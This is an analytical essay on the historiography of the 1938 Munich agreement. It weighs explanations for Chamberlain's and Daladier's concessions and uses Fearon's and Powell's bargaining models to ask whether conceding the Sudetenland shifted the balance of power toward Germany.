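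Chamberlain's private papers do not settle the matter. Finney finds both hard-headed calculation and foolish optimism in them, so a selective reader can make either case. Sidney Aster has claimed that the papers prove the case against Chamberlain, but several revisionists had used the same letters to defend him. Aster's own 1973 book was broadly revisionist. Brian McKercher called Munich "cold-blooded realpolitik" in 1991, but by 1996 he was denouncing appeasement as an unrealistic and disastrous break with British tradition, though there had been no major archival discovery in between.

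*Churchill, Chamberlain and Historians* (2022), the opening chapter of Peden's book, gives several reasons why historians still disagree. They use "appeasement" in different senses, some of them insulting, and are vague about deterrence, the other half of Chamberlain's policy. They guess differently about what would have happened under another policy. They also repeat old quarrels between government departments, depending on whose records they read. The Treasury's files suggest that Britain could not afford an arms race, while the writings of Germany's critics in the Foreign Office give the impression that Chamberlain ignored good advice.

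Finney's broader explanation is that verdicts on appeasement have followed how the British saw their own country. Writers who assumed that Britain was powerful blamed Chamberlain, writers who lived through its decline forgave him, and opinion turned against him again after victory in the Falklands War of 1982. This explains quite well why each view became popular when it did, though a popular view may still be correct. It is less persuasive about individual historians, since some of the keenest revisionists of the 1980s were young Conservatives working under Margaret Thatcher while she was reviving the Churchillian version.

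### Bombs, money and the Dominions

Ministers in 1938 expected air war to be a catastrophe. The Air Staff estimated in 1937 that sixty days of German bombing would kill 600,000 people in Britain and injure 1.2 million. Bombing killed 23,767 civilians in the last four months of 1940, about 200 a day compared with the 10,000 a day forecast. Harold Macmillan, who was prime minister during the Cuban missile crisis, later said that people in the 1930s had thought of air war much as people in the 1960s thought of nuclear war. Peden considers this only a slight exaggeration.

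The fear was mistaken but sincere, and it must be given some weight in explaining the concessions. The Chiefs of Staff, who commanded the armed services, added to it in 1937 by warning that they could not foresee a time when Britain would be strong enough to face Germany, Italy and Japan together. They asked for diplomacy to reduce the number of enemies. E-International Relations' *Appeasement and the Munich Crisis*, a student essay based on the specialist literature, quotes the warning. Critics of the revisionists answer that the Chiefs were describing the worst case, because a war over Czechoslovakia would not necessarily have brought in Japan.

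The financial argument is better than it sounds today. The Treasury called economic stability the "fourth arm of defence". It expected any war with Germany to be long, and thought Britain would win by blockade and staying power if it did not ruin its economy first. Even John Maynard Keynes, a critic of Treasury caution, thought in 1937 that borrowing for rearmament might cause inflation and strain the balance of payments. Peden calls Niall Ferguson "more Keynesian than Keynes" for arguing since then that Britain should have conscripted its unemployed and fought a preventive war.

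But the limit on defence spending could be raised. Wilson himself questioned the Treasury's estimates in 1937, and said that if defence needed more money by 1942, the chancellor could cut other spending. In the spring of 1938 the Cabinet authorised the Air Ministry to take as many aircraft as industry could build over two years, up to 12,000. After that, faster production depended mainly on controls over firms and workers, which the government did not want to impose.

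Events after Munich are more damaging to the revisionist claim that military weakness forced Britain into conciliation, because the policy of conciliation was then holding back rearmament. The Air Ministry asked for a much larger programme. Wilson advised on 1 November that Britain could hardly match German output without putting the aircraft industry on a war footing, and that the Germans would take the announcement of such a step as a decision to sabotage the declaration Hitler had signed with Chamberlain. The Cabinet gave priority to fighters and ordered only enough bombers to keep the factories and their workers busy.

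Most of the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the empire such as Canada and Australia, did not want to fight for Czechoslovakia. Caquet (2019), in *How the British and French Saw the 1938 Munich Appeasement*, reports that South Africa and Canada wanted no European commitments, that Australia's high commissioner in London favoured ceding the Sudetenland, and that only his New Zealand colleague was more hawkish. Chamberlain told the Cabinet that this reluctance weighed heavily with him. Yet six months later he guaranteed Poland although the Dominions still opposed such commitments, and presented them with a decision already made. The two cases differ somewhat because Hitler had occupied Prague in between, but the Dominions' reluctance can hardly have forced Chamberlain to concede in September 1938 if he could set it aside in March 1939.

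### What the public wanted

Nicolson blamed public opinion in 1939, and defenders of Chamberlain have done so ever since. He received 20,000 letters and telegrams of thanks after Munich, and crowds cheered both him and Daladier on their return. Pollsters had only just begun work in the two countries, but they left some figures, which Caquet collects:

| Survey | For the leader's policy | Against | Undecided |
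|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Mass-Observation, 20 September 1938 | 22% | 40% | Not given |
| Britain, just after Munich | 57% | 33% | 10% |
| France, early October 1938 | 57% | 37% | 6% |

The polls taken after Munich measured satisfaction that war had been avoided, so they cannot show what the public would have accepted beforehand. The full terms were not yet known, and many people believed that Hitler had made real concessions. Even then, a third of British respondents were dissatisfied, 72 per cent wanted more spent on defence, and 70 per cent of French respondents said their country must resist any further demand. The September survey was better timed, taken the day after the Anglo-French proposals went to Prague, but it was statistically less reliable. Mass-Observation described 40 per cent of its respondents as "indignantly anti-Chamberlain", but they did not necessarily want to fight.

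The government had also shaped the public opinion it later used as an excuse. Wilson met newspaper owners to enlist their support for appeasement and warned the BBC to censor itself. The BBC's director-general, John Reith, was already inclined to support the government. According to Australian Book Review, he reasoned that since the BBC was for the people and the government was for the people, the BBC must be for the government.

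By the end of the crisis Wilson was using public opinion to argue the other way. On 28 September he told a German representative in London that Britain would declare war if Hitler insisted on a military occupation, because the public believed that democratic freedom was at stake. He was trying to frighten Hitler, so his claim is limited evidence of what the public thought, but Chamberlain's closest adviser could at least plausibly make it. Caquet concludes that opinion was divided and that a determined government could have led it towards resistance. That seems right for late September. It is harder to know whether it was also true in the spring, before most people had given Czechoslovakia much thought.

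### What Chamberlain thought Hitler wanted

If the Sudeten Germans had a right to choose their country, a war to stop them would violate a principle that Britain had professed since 1919. This plainly troubled people in London. On 17 September Warren Fisher, the head of the civil service, told Wilson that Chamberlain had "sold the fort". Wilson complained afterwards that nobody would tell him what the alternative to self-determination was. Fisher's own answer was a real vote, supervised by an international police force and held after Germany had demobilised and tempers had cooled.

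A government that cared mainly about self-determination would have wanted that vote. Britain dropped it the next day because Daladier feared that Germany would use plebiscites to claim land elsewhere, including French Alsace. As early as March, Wilson had told a German diplomat that he hoped Germany would achieve its aims in Austria and Czechoslovakia as far as possible without force. Self-determination made the concession respectable and made it hard to explain to British voters what a war would be for, but it does not seem to have driven the policy.

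Chamberlain's opinion of Hitler mattered more, and a disagreement in the Cabinet lets us test how much. Back from Godesberg on 24 September, Chamberlain said he believed Hitler's claim that he wanted to unite the German race and did not want to dominate Europe. Chamberlain was ready to accept the new terms, and Halifax agreed at first. But a secret intelligence report of 18 September had apparently impressed Halifax. It said that Germany meant to reduce central and south-eastern Europe to vassal status, and later Belgium, Holland and Scandinavia as well. Late that evening Halifax talked with Alexander Cadogan, his chief official, and the next day he told the Cabinet that his position was changing and that Britain should join in if the Czechs refused the terms and France went to war for them.

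On 27 September Wilson proposed a telegram suggesting that Prague withdraw its troops and let the Germans in. Halifax said this amounted to complete capitulation, and the Cabinet stopped the telegram.

Halifax changed his policy over that weekend because he had changed his mind about Hitler, even though nothing had changed about the bombers, the budget or the Dominions. This is good evidence for Parker's view, but it is limited because Halifax was rejecting the Godesberg terms and had already agreed to give Germany the Sudetenland. The intelligence report with the bleak view of Hitler also recommended a peaceful transfer, on the grounds that a transfer could not be prevented. So the constraints, or at least a shared belief in them, help explain why so few people in the government opposed the cession. Chamberlain's trust in Hitler explains why he would have accepted the Godesberg terms too.

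Chamberlain had little basis for his trust in Hitler. At Berchtesgaden, German officials told Wilson that Chamberlain had impressed Hitler, and one of them said Hitler felt he had been speaking to "a man". Chamberlain kept a copy of Wilson's report and repeated the compliment to his sisters. Ivone Kirkpatrick, of the Berlin embassy, told the same official that his attempt at similar flattery was "bunkum".

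Chamberlain had also heard a concrete alternative. On 31 August Halifax passed on Churchill's suggestion that Britain, France and the Soviet Union jointly warn Germany that an invasion of Czechoslovakia would "raise capital issues for all three powers". Wilson advised against it, partly on a theory about Hitler, who he said would be infuriated by the Soviet Union's inclusion. He also raised a practical constraint, doubting that any of the three was in a position to threaten anyone. Halifax's private warning of 9 September was not delivered either, because the ambassador in Berlin wrote that it would make Hitler lose control and ministers let him withhold it.

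### Why Daladier went along

Daladier had fewer illusions about Hitler than Chamberlain did. David Boyle writes in *The Munich Agreement*, published by Aspects of History, that Daladier called the crowd cheering his return "morons". The misreading of Hitler that explains much about Chamberlain therefore explains little about France.

France's weakness looked worse to the French than Britain's did to the British. General Vuillemin, the head of the French air force, toured German air bases and factories in August 1938 and came home saying his force would not last a fortnight. Government experts put German production at 800 aircraft a month, against 50 in France. When France called up part of its army on 24 September, investors began hoarding money and over the next five days cancelled 448 million francs' worth of subscriptions to defence bonds. E-International Relations takes these figures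 from Robert Young and Martin Thomas, who have studied French policy in the crisis. It adds that the French, like the British, overestimated German strength.

Britain could send France only two divisions in the first six months of a war, and Belgium, which had gone neutral, would no longer let French troops cross its territory. If Czechoslovakia collapsed in a few weeks, as the French feared, France would face the German army almost alone. A French prime minister who believed all this would not want to fight without Britain.

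French leaders also found their dependence on Britain convenient. It let them appear loyal to Prague while Britain made the concessions, and they could tell themselves that London had left them no choice. This explanation fits the foreign minister, Bonnet, better than Daladier, who seems to have felt the humiliation keenly. When Chamberlain asked the two men on 25 September what France would do if Germany marched, they were evasive.

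### Whether the leaders meant to buy time

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders conceded to postpone a war they thought would come anyway, and reject the idea that they were naive. They define appeasement as a strategy of sustained, one-sided concessions meant to avoid war at least in the short term. They distinguish three versions by their aims: removing an adversary's grievances so that war becomes unlikely, settling with a lesser threat to concentrate on a greater one, and buying time to rearm or find allies. They place Britain in the third group. In their account, its leaders understood the Nazi threat, believed the balance of power had shifted towards Germany by 1936, and expected British rearmament to reverse that shift by the end of the decade.

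This is a claim about what people intended, and it can be true even if the time gained didn't help Britain. Some of the record supports it. Robert Vansittart, then the top official at the Foreign Office, wrote in 1936 that diplomacy's job was "holding the situation until at least 1939". Britain went on rearming throughout, and nobody in London treated Munich as a reason to stop. Wilson later said that Chamberlain had wanted to gain time so that Britain would be ready for war if it came.

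The words "if it came" give the difficulty away. In the same account Wilson put keeping the peace first among Chamberlain's aims and rearmament second. And Chamberlain's conduct after Munich is not what one would expect from a man who thought war was on its way:

- He hoped to follow Munich with an agreement to limit arms, and the Cabinet held back bomber production in the meantime.
- In November MI5, the security service, sent him a report on Hitler's plans, complete with Hitler's insults about him to make sure he read it. He went on hoping for a sign that Hitler would help to pacify the world.
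- On 18 March 1939, three days after German troops entered Prague, he told the Cabinet that it was no longer possible to rely on any of Hitler's assurances. He could not have stopped relying on them unless he had relied on them before.

Ripsman and Levy answer the first of these. A government playing for time also wants to avoid provoking its enemy, and Wilson had warned that if Britain rapidly built more aircraft, Hitler would speed up his own programme. Giving priority to fighters makes sense for a country that expects bombers. But it would have been strange to want an arms-limitation treaty with a man one expected to fight. On the flight home, Chamberlain offered the defence that if Hitler broke his signed promise, the whole world would see it. This looks like an afterthought, and Boyle treats it as one.

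Barros, Imlay and colleagues took up the dispute with Ripsman and Levy in *Correspondence* (2009). The disagreement may come partly from the word "leaders", which covers people with different aims. Vansittart and the Chiefs of Staff were buying time, and the Chiefs wanted no war before they were ready for one. Chamberlain was hoping for peace while preparing in case it failed. The two policies looked much the same until Munich, but afterwards they required different numbers of bombers.

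### The domestic explanation

In *When States Appease* (2015), Peter Trubowitz and Peter Harris argue that leaders appease when security is scarce and they also have domestic priorities that compete with defence. A government under threat can normally arm itself, but if arming would lose it the political support it depends on, a concession abroad becomes attractive because it requires neither taxes nor soldiers.

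Wilson's files contain plenty of evidence for this. In October 1935 Chamberlain, then chancellor, assured industrialists that the government did not want to impose controls on business. In the recession of 1938 Wilson hoped that progress in talks with Germany and Italy would restore business confidence. Aircraft production could not rise until the trade unions agreed to new working practices, and one minister worried in March that they would demand in return that Britain use arms to support Czechoslovakia. Baldwin had promised not to introduce conscription, and Chamberlain felt he could not break the promise until events had frightened the country, as they had by April 1939.

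Trubowitz and Harris's theory explains the pace of rearmament and the timing of the change in policy well, but it explains the decisions of September 1938 less well. Halifax belonged to the same party as Chamberlain and needed the same voters, but reached a different conclusion. The domestic priorities were also partly Chamberlain's own work, since he had run the Treasury for almost six years before becoming prime minister. A critic who sides with Parker could therefore accept everything Trubowitz and Harris say and still question how far Chamberlain had chosen those priorities himself.

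Domestic politics may also explain why the concession took the form it did. Chamberlain had thought since 1936 about returning some of Germany's former colonies as part of a general settlement. The idea met opposition in those colonies, and after the Nazi attacks on Jews in November 1938 Wilson and Cadogan agreed that nothing could be done for now. Britain thus never gave up a colony, while the Cabinet took two days after Berchtesgaden to accept the principle of giving up part of Czechoslovakia. The comparison is rough, because Hitler was threatening war over the Sudetenland and not over Africa. But the Czechs had no votes in Britain and no minister to speak for them in the Cabinet. Paul Kennedy, who had earlier been sympathetic to the appeasers, wrote in 1986 that historians should pay more attention to the "contempt and indifference" many leading Englishmen felt towards that part of Europe.

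### What evidence can settle

Some of these disputes are about facts, and archival evidence has changed them. We now know that the casualty forecasts were wildly wrong, that ministers believed them, that Downing Street managed the press, and that Chamberlain told his colleagues he trusted Hitler. "Cato" was wrong to say that Chamberlain simply neglected rearmament. The Cabinet minutes count against the revisionists who portrayed him as a cool realist with no faith in Hitler's word.

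Historians also disagree about whether another policy would have worked. Parker's case depends on the claim that an alliance would have deterred Hitler or beaten him sooner. Andrew Stedman examined the alternatives, including the League of Nations, alliances and faster rearmament, and concluded that none of them would have deterred Hitler. Boyle thinks that German generals would probably have overthrown Hitler if he had ordered an attack in 1938, while Watt doubted it. Both are guessing, because nobody carried out the plot. Charmley's critics also have to judge an untried policy, since he asks whether Britain might have kept its empire by staying out and letting Hitler and Stalin exhaust each other.

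Files may yet reveal Stalin's intentions, though Parker still thought the evidence lacking in 2000. Michael Jabara Carley, who worked in the Moscow archives, has no doubt that Britain and France could have had a Soviet alliance in the summer of 1939 if Chamberlain had not been prejudiced against communism. Keith Neilson replies that Britain had good reasons to examine Soviet offers critically. Even a signed order from Stalin to help Czechoslovakia would not show how his army would have got there or how Hitler would have reacted.

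## How the concession changed the balance of power

After Munich, Czechoslovakia still had an army, but Germany held the forts and mountains that the army had prepared to defend. In March 1939 German troops occupied Prague without a battle and took the army's weapons. Whatever Chamberlain meant to do with the months he gained, the concession at Munich had made the occupation much easier for Germany.

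On 26 September 1938 Hitler publicly repeated his assurance to Chamberlain, telling a Berlin audience that after the Sudetenland there would be "no more territorial problems for Germany in Europe". The Nuremberg judgment, reproduced on the history website PHDN, quotes the speech. In February 1939 he told his commanders that everything he had done in 1938 followed from decisions going back to 1933 (*Hitler’s Secret Speech to Military Commanders*, 1939).

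Hitler used one concession to justify another in his speech to the German parliament on 28 April, an extract of which was published as *No. 21* (1939). The previous November, Germany and Italy had settled Hungary's claims on Czechoslovakia without Britain and France, which had not objected. Hitler argued that what remained of the country therefore had nothing more to do with Munich, and that his solution was "not subject to English supervision or criticism". In the same speech he renounced the treaty that limited the size of Germany's navy.

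### Fearon's model

A state can keep raising its demands without a master plan whenever gaining land also makes it stronger, as the political scientist James Fearon (1996) shows in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. In his model, two states divide a territory, and the aggressor holds a share *x* between 0 and 1. In each round the aggressor takes a new share, and the defender either accepts this or goes to war. Both states suffer losses in a war, and the winner keeps the whole territory permanently.

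The function *p*(*x*) gives the aggressor's chance of winning a war when it holds the share *x*. If the defender fights at once, the odds depend on the old division, because the aggressor has not had time to use its new gains militarily. If the defender accepts, the aggressor gets that time, and the concession causes a power shift that leaves the defender with worse odds in the next round.

Let *c* be the defender's cost of war, and let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one. The aggressor picks the new share *x′* that makes the defender exactly indifferent between two choices:

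- fight now, which is worth (1 − *p*(*x*))/(1 − δ) − *c*;
- accept, keep 1 − *x′* for this round, and retain the option of fighting next time from a weaker position, which is worth (1 − *x′*) + δ[(1 − *p*(*x′*))/(1 − δ) − *c*].

Dividing by 1 − δ adds up the value of holding the whole territory in this round and every later one.

If an aggressor's chance of winning a war rises smoothly with the territory it gains, it can always find a slice so thin that the defender cannot credibly threaten to fight over it, because a war would do the defender more harm than losing the slice. The aggressor takes one slice, its odds improve, and it takes another, without a war breaking out. Fearon calls this "salami tactics", a term he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling.

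In the simplest case, where *p*(*x*) = *x*, each slice has the size *c*(1 − δ)². If war costs *c* = 0.05, a defender that ignores the future (δ = 0) loses 0.05 of the territory per round, while one that gives the next round nine-tenths as much weight as the current one (δ = 0.9) loses only 0.0005. If the land did not affect military strength, the same patient defender would give up 0.005 at once and nothing afterwards. It therefore concedes a tenth as much at a time when the land confers power, but the aggressor still eventually gets everything, after about a thousand rounds if the two start equal.

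### A worked example

In this illustrative example, the defender gives the future no weight (δ = 0), so the condition above reduces to *x′* = *p*(*x*) + *c*. The aggressor can demand a share equal to its chance of winning plus the defender's cost of war (*c* = 0.05). Both states start with half the territory and an even chance of winning.

In the steep version, *p* = 0.5 + 1.5(*x* − 0.5), up to a maximum of 1, so a small gain in land greatly improves the aggressor's odds. In the flat version, *p* = 0.5 + 0.5(*x* − 0.5), and the same gain improves them a third as much.

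| Round | Steep: aggressor's share | Steep: its chance of winning | Flat: aggressor's share | Flat: its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.69 | 0.575 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 5 | All | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Both versions start with the same demand, so a defender could not tell them apart from that demand alone. In the steep version, each demand is 50 percent larger than the last, until the defender has no chance of winning a war and gives up the rest of its territory to avoid fighting one. In the flat version, each demand is half the size of the last, and the total never exceeds a tenth of the territory.

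In the flat version, the aggressor's share of the land settles at 0.60 whether it starts above or below that level. If the aggressor began with 0.80, it would have to hand some land back, because the defender would have a 35 per cent chance of winning everything and would rather fight than keep only a fifth. The steep version has a tipping point at 0.40. An aggressor that started below it would have to make the concessions itself and would lose nearly everything.

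Fearon connects the slope with what international relations scholars call the offence-defence balance. The curve is steep where attackers have the advantage, because a small edge in resources can decide a war, and flat where defence is easy, because even a small country has a fair chance. He finds much the same pattern when the two sides bargain in other ways, as long as either can choose to fight in any round and the division keeps moving in one direction.

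### Land with forts on it

The smooth curve suits land that is much alike throughout, but the Sudetenland was about a fifth of Czechoslovakia and held nearly all of the country's prepared defences. Fearon also considers the case where *p*, the odds of victory, jumps at some point, possibly because of mountains, rivers or border fortifications. In that case, the aggressor cannot take a piece of land small enough to leave the odds almost unchanged. If the aggressor is unhappy enough with the existing division to fight, and the defender cares enough about the future, the defender will choose war over any concession.

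This is a commitment problem. Both states would do better if the aggressor took a little land and stopped, but once it is past the mountains it gains by demanding more, and nothing can hold it to a promise to stop. The defender knows this in advance. A defender as short-sighted as the one in the example would still give up the forts, because the jump in the aggressor's power hurts it only in the next round.

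By this logic Czechoslovakia should have fought for its frontier, but its chance of winning had already collapsed when France threatened to stay out. Britain and France gave up no land of their own. Their loss came only later, when they had to face Germany without the Czechoslovak army. Fearon's model has only two states, so it does not cover this case directly, but its warning about the next round also applies to powers that concede another state's land.

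The model also includes only land as a source of strength. In 1938 Germany, Britain and France were all rearming, so the balance of power would have shifted even if no territory had changed hands. The change between 1938 and 1939 therefore reflects both what Germany took from Czechoslovakia and what each country built in the meantime.

### What Germany took

Germany first gained Czechoslovakia's border districts. In March 1939 it also took the Czechoslovak army's weapons, the national bank's reserves and the Škoda works, one of Europe's main arms manufacturers.

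Ferguson (2006), in *The Pity of Peace*, writes that Germany seized 1.5 million rifles, 750 aircraft, 600 tanks and 2,000 field guns from Czechoslovakia when it occupied the Sudetenland. The military historian Williamson Murray (2014) dates the seizure of Czech arms to the following March. Murray's date makes more sense, since the Munich terms did not stop the Czechoslovak army from taking its movable equipment with it. His date also makes the sequence resemble Fearon's, because Germany first gained the frontier, which removed the defences protecting the arsenal, and seized the arsenal later.

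The first press reports exaggerated Germany's gains in aircraft. A dispatch from Prague on 15 March, in Papers Past, reported 2,000 or more modern military aircraft. Within a week the Berlin correspondent of *The Times*, quoted in Papers Past's *Czech ’Planes*, reported 1,500 confiscated aircraft, only a limited number of them modern. He thought the greatest gain was in industrial, armament and agricultural equipment.

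He also reported that Germany had acquired £17 million in gold and foreign exchange. According to Ferguson, Britain was losing more than that every month by July 1939. But Germany had used up its hard currency by the autumn of 1938 and needed foreign money to buy raw materials. Murray writes that in January 1939 Hitler cut the armed forces' steel by 30 per cent, copper by 20 per cent and aluminium by 47 per cent. Murray thinks these shortages persuaded Hitler to take the rest of Czechoslovakia.

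According to Murray, the weapons equipped four German infantry divisions and all the divisions of the Waffen-SS, the Nazi Party's own army, that invaded France in 1940. Germany sold many of the others to Balkan countries for hard currency. Škoda was still producing arms for Germany in 1945, after the other big manufacturers had stopped.

The Czech tanks mattered most. Three of the ten panzer (armoured) divisions that attacked in the west in May 1940 had them, including the Seventh, under Erwin Rommel. Those divisions also used German tanks, which is consistent with Ferguson's estimate that a little over one in ten of the tanks in the campaign were Czech-built. Murray says the ten divisions only just broke through the French defences in the Ardennes. Seven would not necessarily have failed, since with eighteen months' notice Germany might have found other tanks or used those it had differently.

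### The forces in September 1938

The German army of 1938 had three armoured divisions, equipped with light tanks that Murray says were already obsolete. A year later it had six, and the first medium tanks were arriving. Ferguson gives Germany 75 divisions in all and Czechoslovakia 35. Estimates of how many divisions Germany could send against the Czechs ranged from 24, by the British military attaché in Paris, to all 75, which the Czechs prepared for.

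Czechoslovakia needed only five days to arm its million men, according to The Smart Set's *Before It’s Too Late*, an interview with Caquet, which also describes mined roads and reinforced fortifications along the border. Ferguson cites German reserve officers who told a British journalist in 1939 that they could perhaps have gone round the Czech defences but could not have reduced them. German accounts from February 1939, in Papers Past, praised the design but called the system "completely unfinished", with some sections unarmed. Neither is neutral evidence, since the published accounts made the point that Germany would have won anyway, and the officers were talking about a battle they never fought.

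Chamberlain wrote to his sister in March 1938 that nothing France or Britain could do would save Czechoslovakia from being overrun. Murray accepts that Czechoslovakia's strategic position looked hopeless, but he considers the country better armed than Poland and much easier to defend. Even a successful invasion would have cost Germany men, fuel and tanks, and left it with fewer working Czech weapons.

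Germany's western frontier was weaker still. General Alfred Jodl, who headed the operations staff of the armed forces, counted five regular and seven reserve divisions there to hold off a hundred French ones, behind unfinished fortifications. France's advantage mattered only if it attacked. Murray himself expects few French incursions, because the French army still thought in terms of the First World War, and Ferguson notes with some disbelief that Britain and France held no staff talks during the crisis. A German army fighting in the east was therefore in less danger from France than it would seem from the number of divisions.

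The German air force was changing over to new aircraft, and barely half the planes in its combat squadrons could fly on a given day. Its chief of supply reported in November 1938 that it had no reserves of first-line aircraft. The navy had three pocket battleships and only a few submarines, so it could not have stopped a British blockade. Germany produced enough coal but imported most of its other essential materials. It had petrol for perhaps three months of war, and Romania indicated at the end of September that it was about to stop supplying oil. The Reich Defence Committee later judged that if the tension had lasted beyond 10 October, economic catastrophe would have been "inevitable".

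### The German generals

Many of these facts alarmed German commanders. General Ludwig Beck, chief of the general staff, warned that an attack on Czechoslovakia could start a European war that Germany would lose. Murray quotes a naval officer who, in a July 1938 memorandum, called war against Britain and France "a lost war for Germany". Beck resigned in August. According to Ferguson, he then urged his successor, Franz Halder, to join a plot against Hitler that Hans Oster of military intelligence and others were discussing.

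The documents are good evidence of how weak Germany was, because officers wrote them at the time and the supply figures support them, but they still call for some caution. Murray suspects that the British chiefs of staff exaggerated their own weakness in 1938 to get more money for defence. Beck had a similar motive to exaggerate, since he wanted to talk Hitler out of the war, yet Murray is much quicker to discount British pessimism than German.

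The plot against Hitler is weaker evidence. Halder later said that he and his friends had been about to overthrow Hitler when Chamberlain's decision to fly to Germany took away their chance, but this account flattered Halder, who had been one of Hitler's generals. Ferguson, who wants the story to be true, admits that Hitler's opponents were disorganised. Hitler had already removed the war minister and the commander of the army at the start of the year, and put a more compliant man in charge of the army.

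Ferguson also argues that Hitler was backing down by the evening of 27 September because he had realised that Britain and France might fight. If so, greater firmness might have led him to call off the attack, and the plotters would then have lost their best reason to act, which was his reckless order. Critics of Munich should therefore not count both Hitler's retreat and his overthrow as likely results of the same policy.

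### Whether the extra year helped

On 20 September 1938 General Hastings Ismay, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, sent the Cabinet a secret note concluding that if war with Germany had to come, Britain would do better to fight it in six to twelve months (Ismay 1938, *Conclusion of Note from General Ismay to the British Cabinet*). He acknowledged that absorbing Czechoslovakia would raise Germany's prestige and war potential, and would probably let it field stronger land forces against Britain and France. Germany might also keep its lead in bombers. But he thought that with enough effort Britain could catch up in air defence, or at least greatly reduce the gap, which mattered because he saw air attack as Germany's "only chance of a rapid decision".

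Murray complains that the Cabinet never discussed how Britain would be placed if it handed over Czechoslovakia and had to fight a year later. One minister, Oliver Stanley, raised the question, but too late for the chiefs of staff to finish a study of it. Ten days before Munich, however, ministers already had Ismay's note, which was at least the beginning of an answer.

War came eleven months later, within the time Ismay had suggested, and by then Britain's air defences were far better. Five radar stations covered the approaches to London in September 1938, and a year later the chain extended along most of the east and south coasts. Churchill, who thought Munich a disaster, conceded in his history of the war that the air force had only five squadrons of modern Hurricane fighters at the time of the crisis, compared with 26 squadrons of modern fighters by July 1939.

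Ferguson's figures allow a wider comparison, but he dates the earlier set to 1938 in one place and January 1939 in another, so the comparison may miss some of the change that followed Munich.

| | Germany, 1938 or January 1939 | Germany, September 1939 | Britain, 1938 or January 1939 | Britain, September 1939 | France, 1938 or January 1939 | France, September 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 782,000 | 1,366,000 | 376,000 | 394,000 | 581,000 | 629,000 |
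| First-line aircraft | 2,847 | 3,609 | 1,982 | 1,911 | 1,454 | 1,792 |
| Of these, fit to fly | 1,669 | 2,893 | 1,642 | 1,600 | Not given | Not given |
| Aircraft in reserve | Not given | 900 | 412 | 2,200 | 730 | 1,600 |

On land the delay favoured Germany. Its army gained 584,000 men, while the British and French armies together gained 66,000. Germany would have made most of this gain without Munich, but the concession directly deprived its opponents of 35 Czechoslovak divisions.

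In the air, the result depends on which aircraft are counted. By Ferguson's count, Britain and France together had 589 more first-line aircraft than Germany in 1938 but only 94 more in September 1939. The share of German aircraft fit to fly also rose, from 59 to 80 per cent. Ferguson says that Germany added somewhat more aircraft to its front line than Britain added to its reserves, but by his own figures Germany added 762 and Britain 1,788. If reserves are included, and the Luftwaffe's chief of supply was right that Germany had none in 1938, the two allies outnumbered Germany by about 1.6 to 1 in 1938 and 1.7 to 1 in 1939. Overall, neither side gained a clear advantage in the air during the year, though Britain became much better protected and Germany much readier to support an army.

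Murray also objects that Britain wasted much of the time it gained. The Cabinet ordered more fighters after Munich by extending a two-year contract to three years, so the factories did not have to produce them any faster. Chamberlain refused to increase the army's budget until late February 1939. The navy got money for a few minesweepers and twenty escort ships, and permission to order armour plate from Czechoslovakia.

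Delay was also expensive. About £150 million in gold left Britain in the six months before Munich, and as much again in the months after it. Ferguson concludes that Britain could better afford a war in 1938 than in 1939. He adds that German government bonds held their price in London during the Munich crisis but collapsed in 1939. He takes this as a sign that investors expected Britain to win a war in 1938 but not a year later. Prices may have collapsed only because investors thought war, and with it a German default, had become more likely.

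The British chiefs of staff, who wanted any war postponed, wrote on 23 September that Britain could not hope for quick results, but that the empire's resources and Germany's doubtful morale "give us confidence as to the ultimate outcome". Murray treats this paper as a change of mind, but the chiefs could expect to win a long war and still prefer to start it later. Ministers were worried about the start of the war, when they expected Germany to bomb Britain.

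Germany could not have carried out the air attack on Britain that ministers feared. Helmuth Felmy, who commanded the air fleet assigned to operations against Britain, reported in late September that he lacked the means for a war of destruction against it, and one of his staff thought the fleet could inflict only pinpricks. Jeffrey Record, in a study for the US Army, warns that hindsight has distorted judgments of the choices open to Britain and France, but the ministers' fears, though sincere, do not show whether delaying war helped.

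The fighters and the radar were valuable in the summer of 1940, and defenders of Munich can reasonably point to the Battle of Britain. But the Luftwaffe fought that battle from airfields in France and the Low Countries, which the German army had captured a few weeks earlier. Ismay had expected Germany's chance of a quick victory to come from the air, but it came on land, where he had correctly predicted that giving up Czechoslovakia would make Germany stronger. Britain would also have gone on building fighters if war had begun in 1938, and it would have needed them as badly as it did in 1940 only if France had first fallen to a German army with three divisions of light tanks. Murray finds that hard to imagine, and the figures seem to support him. The delay probably helped Germany more than it helped Britain and France, though the French would have had to leave their fortifications and attack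 to benefit from fighting earlier.

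## When conceding is rational, and what it does to reputation

A government can make a sensible decision that turns out badly. In September 1938 Chamberlain did not know which side would make better use of the next year, or what Hitler would demand after the Sudetenland. Political scientists and economists have built models of this problem to work out when a state should give way. Some models have a single aggressor whose aims are uncertain. Others also account for the usual objection to appeasement, that a state that gives way once will soon face demands from other countries too.

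### One aggressor with unknown aims

An aggressor with limited aims stops once it has won what it wants, but one with unlimited aims keeps going. In *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, Powell (1996) models a declining state that cannot tell which kind it faces, with Britain in the 1930s in mind. The state does better to concede if the aggressor's aims are limited, but if they are unlimited it does better to fight soon, because it is getting weaker. Standing firm earlier leaves it stronger if war comes, but makes it more likely to fight a war it could have avoided.

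Suppose, using invented numbers, that a declining state loses 10 if it concedes and the aggressor then stops, and 40 if it fights today. If it concedes and the aggressor does not stop, it has to fight anyway and loses 70 in total, because it has grown weaker. If *q* is the chance that the aggressor's aims are limited, the average loss from conceding is 10*q* + 70(1 − *q*). This equals the loss from fighting today when *q* is one half, so the state should concede only if it thinks limited aims are more likely than not.

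The threshold depends heavily on how delay changes the cost of war. If waiting raises that cost only to 45, the state should concede when the chance that the aggressor has limited aims is above one in seven. If waiting raises it to 100, that chance must be above two in three. If waiting lowers the cost, the state should concede whatever it thinks the aggressor's aims are. Ripsman and Levy place British leaders in this last position, arguing that they conceded to gain time. But the delay probably helped Germany more than Britain and France. If so, Powell's version is closer to the choice Chamberlain faced, and Chamberlain needed good grounds for thinking that Hitler would stop.

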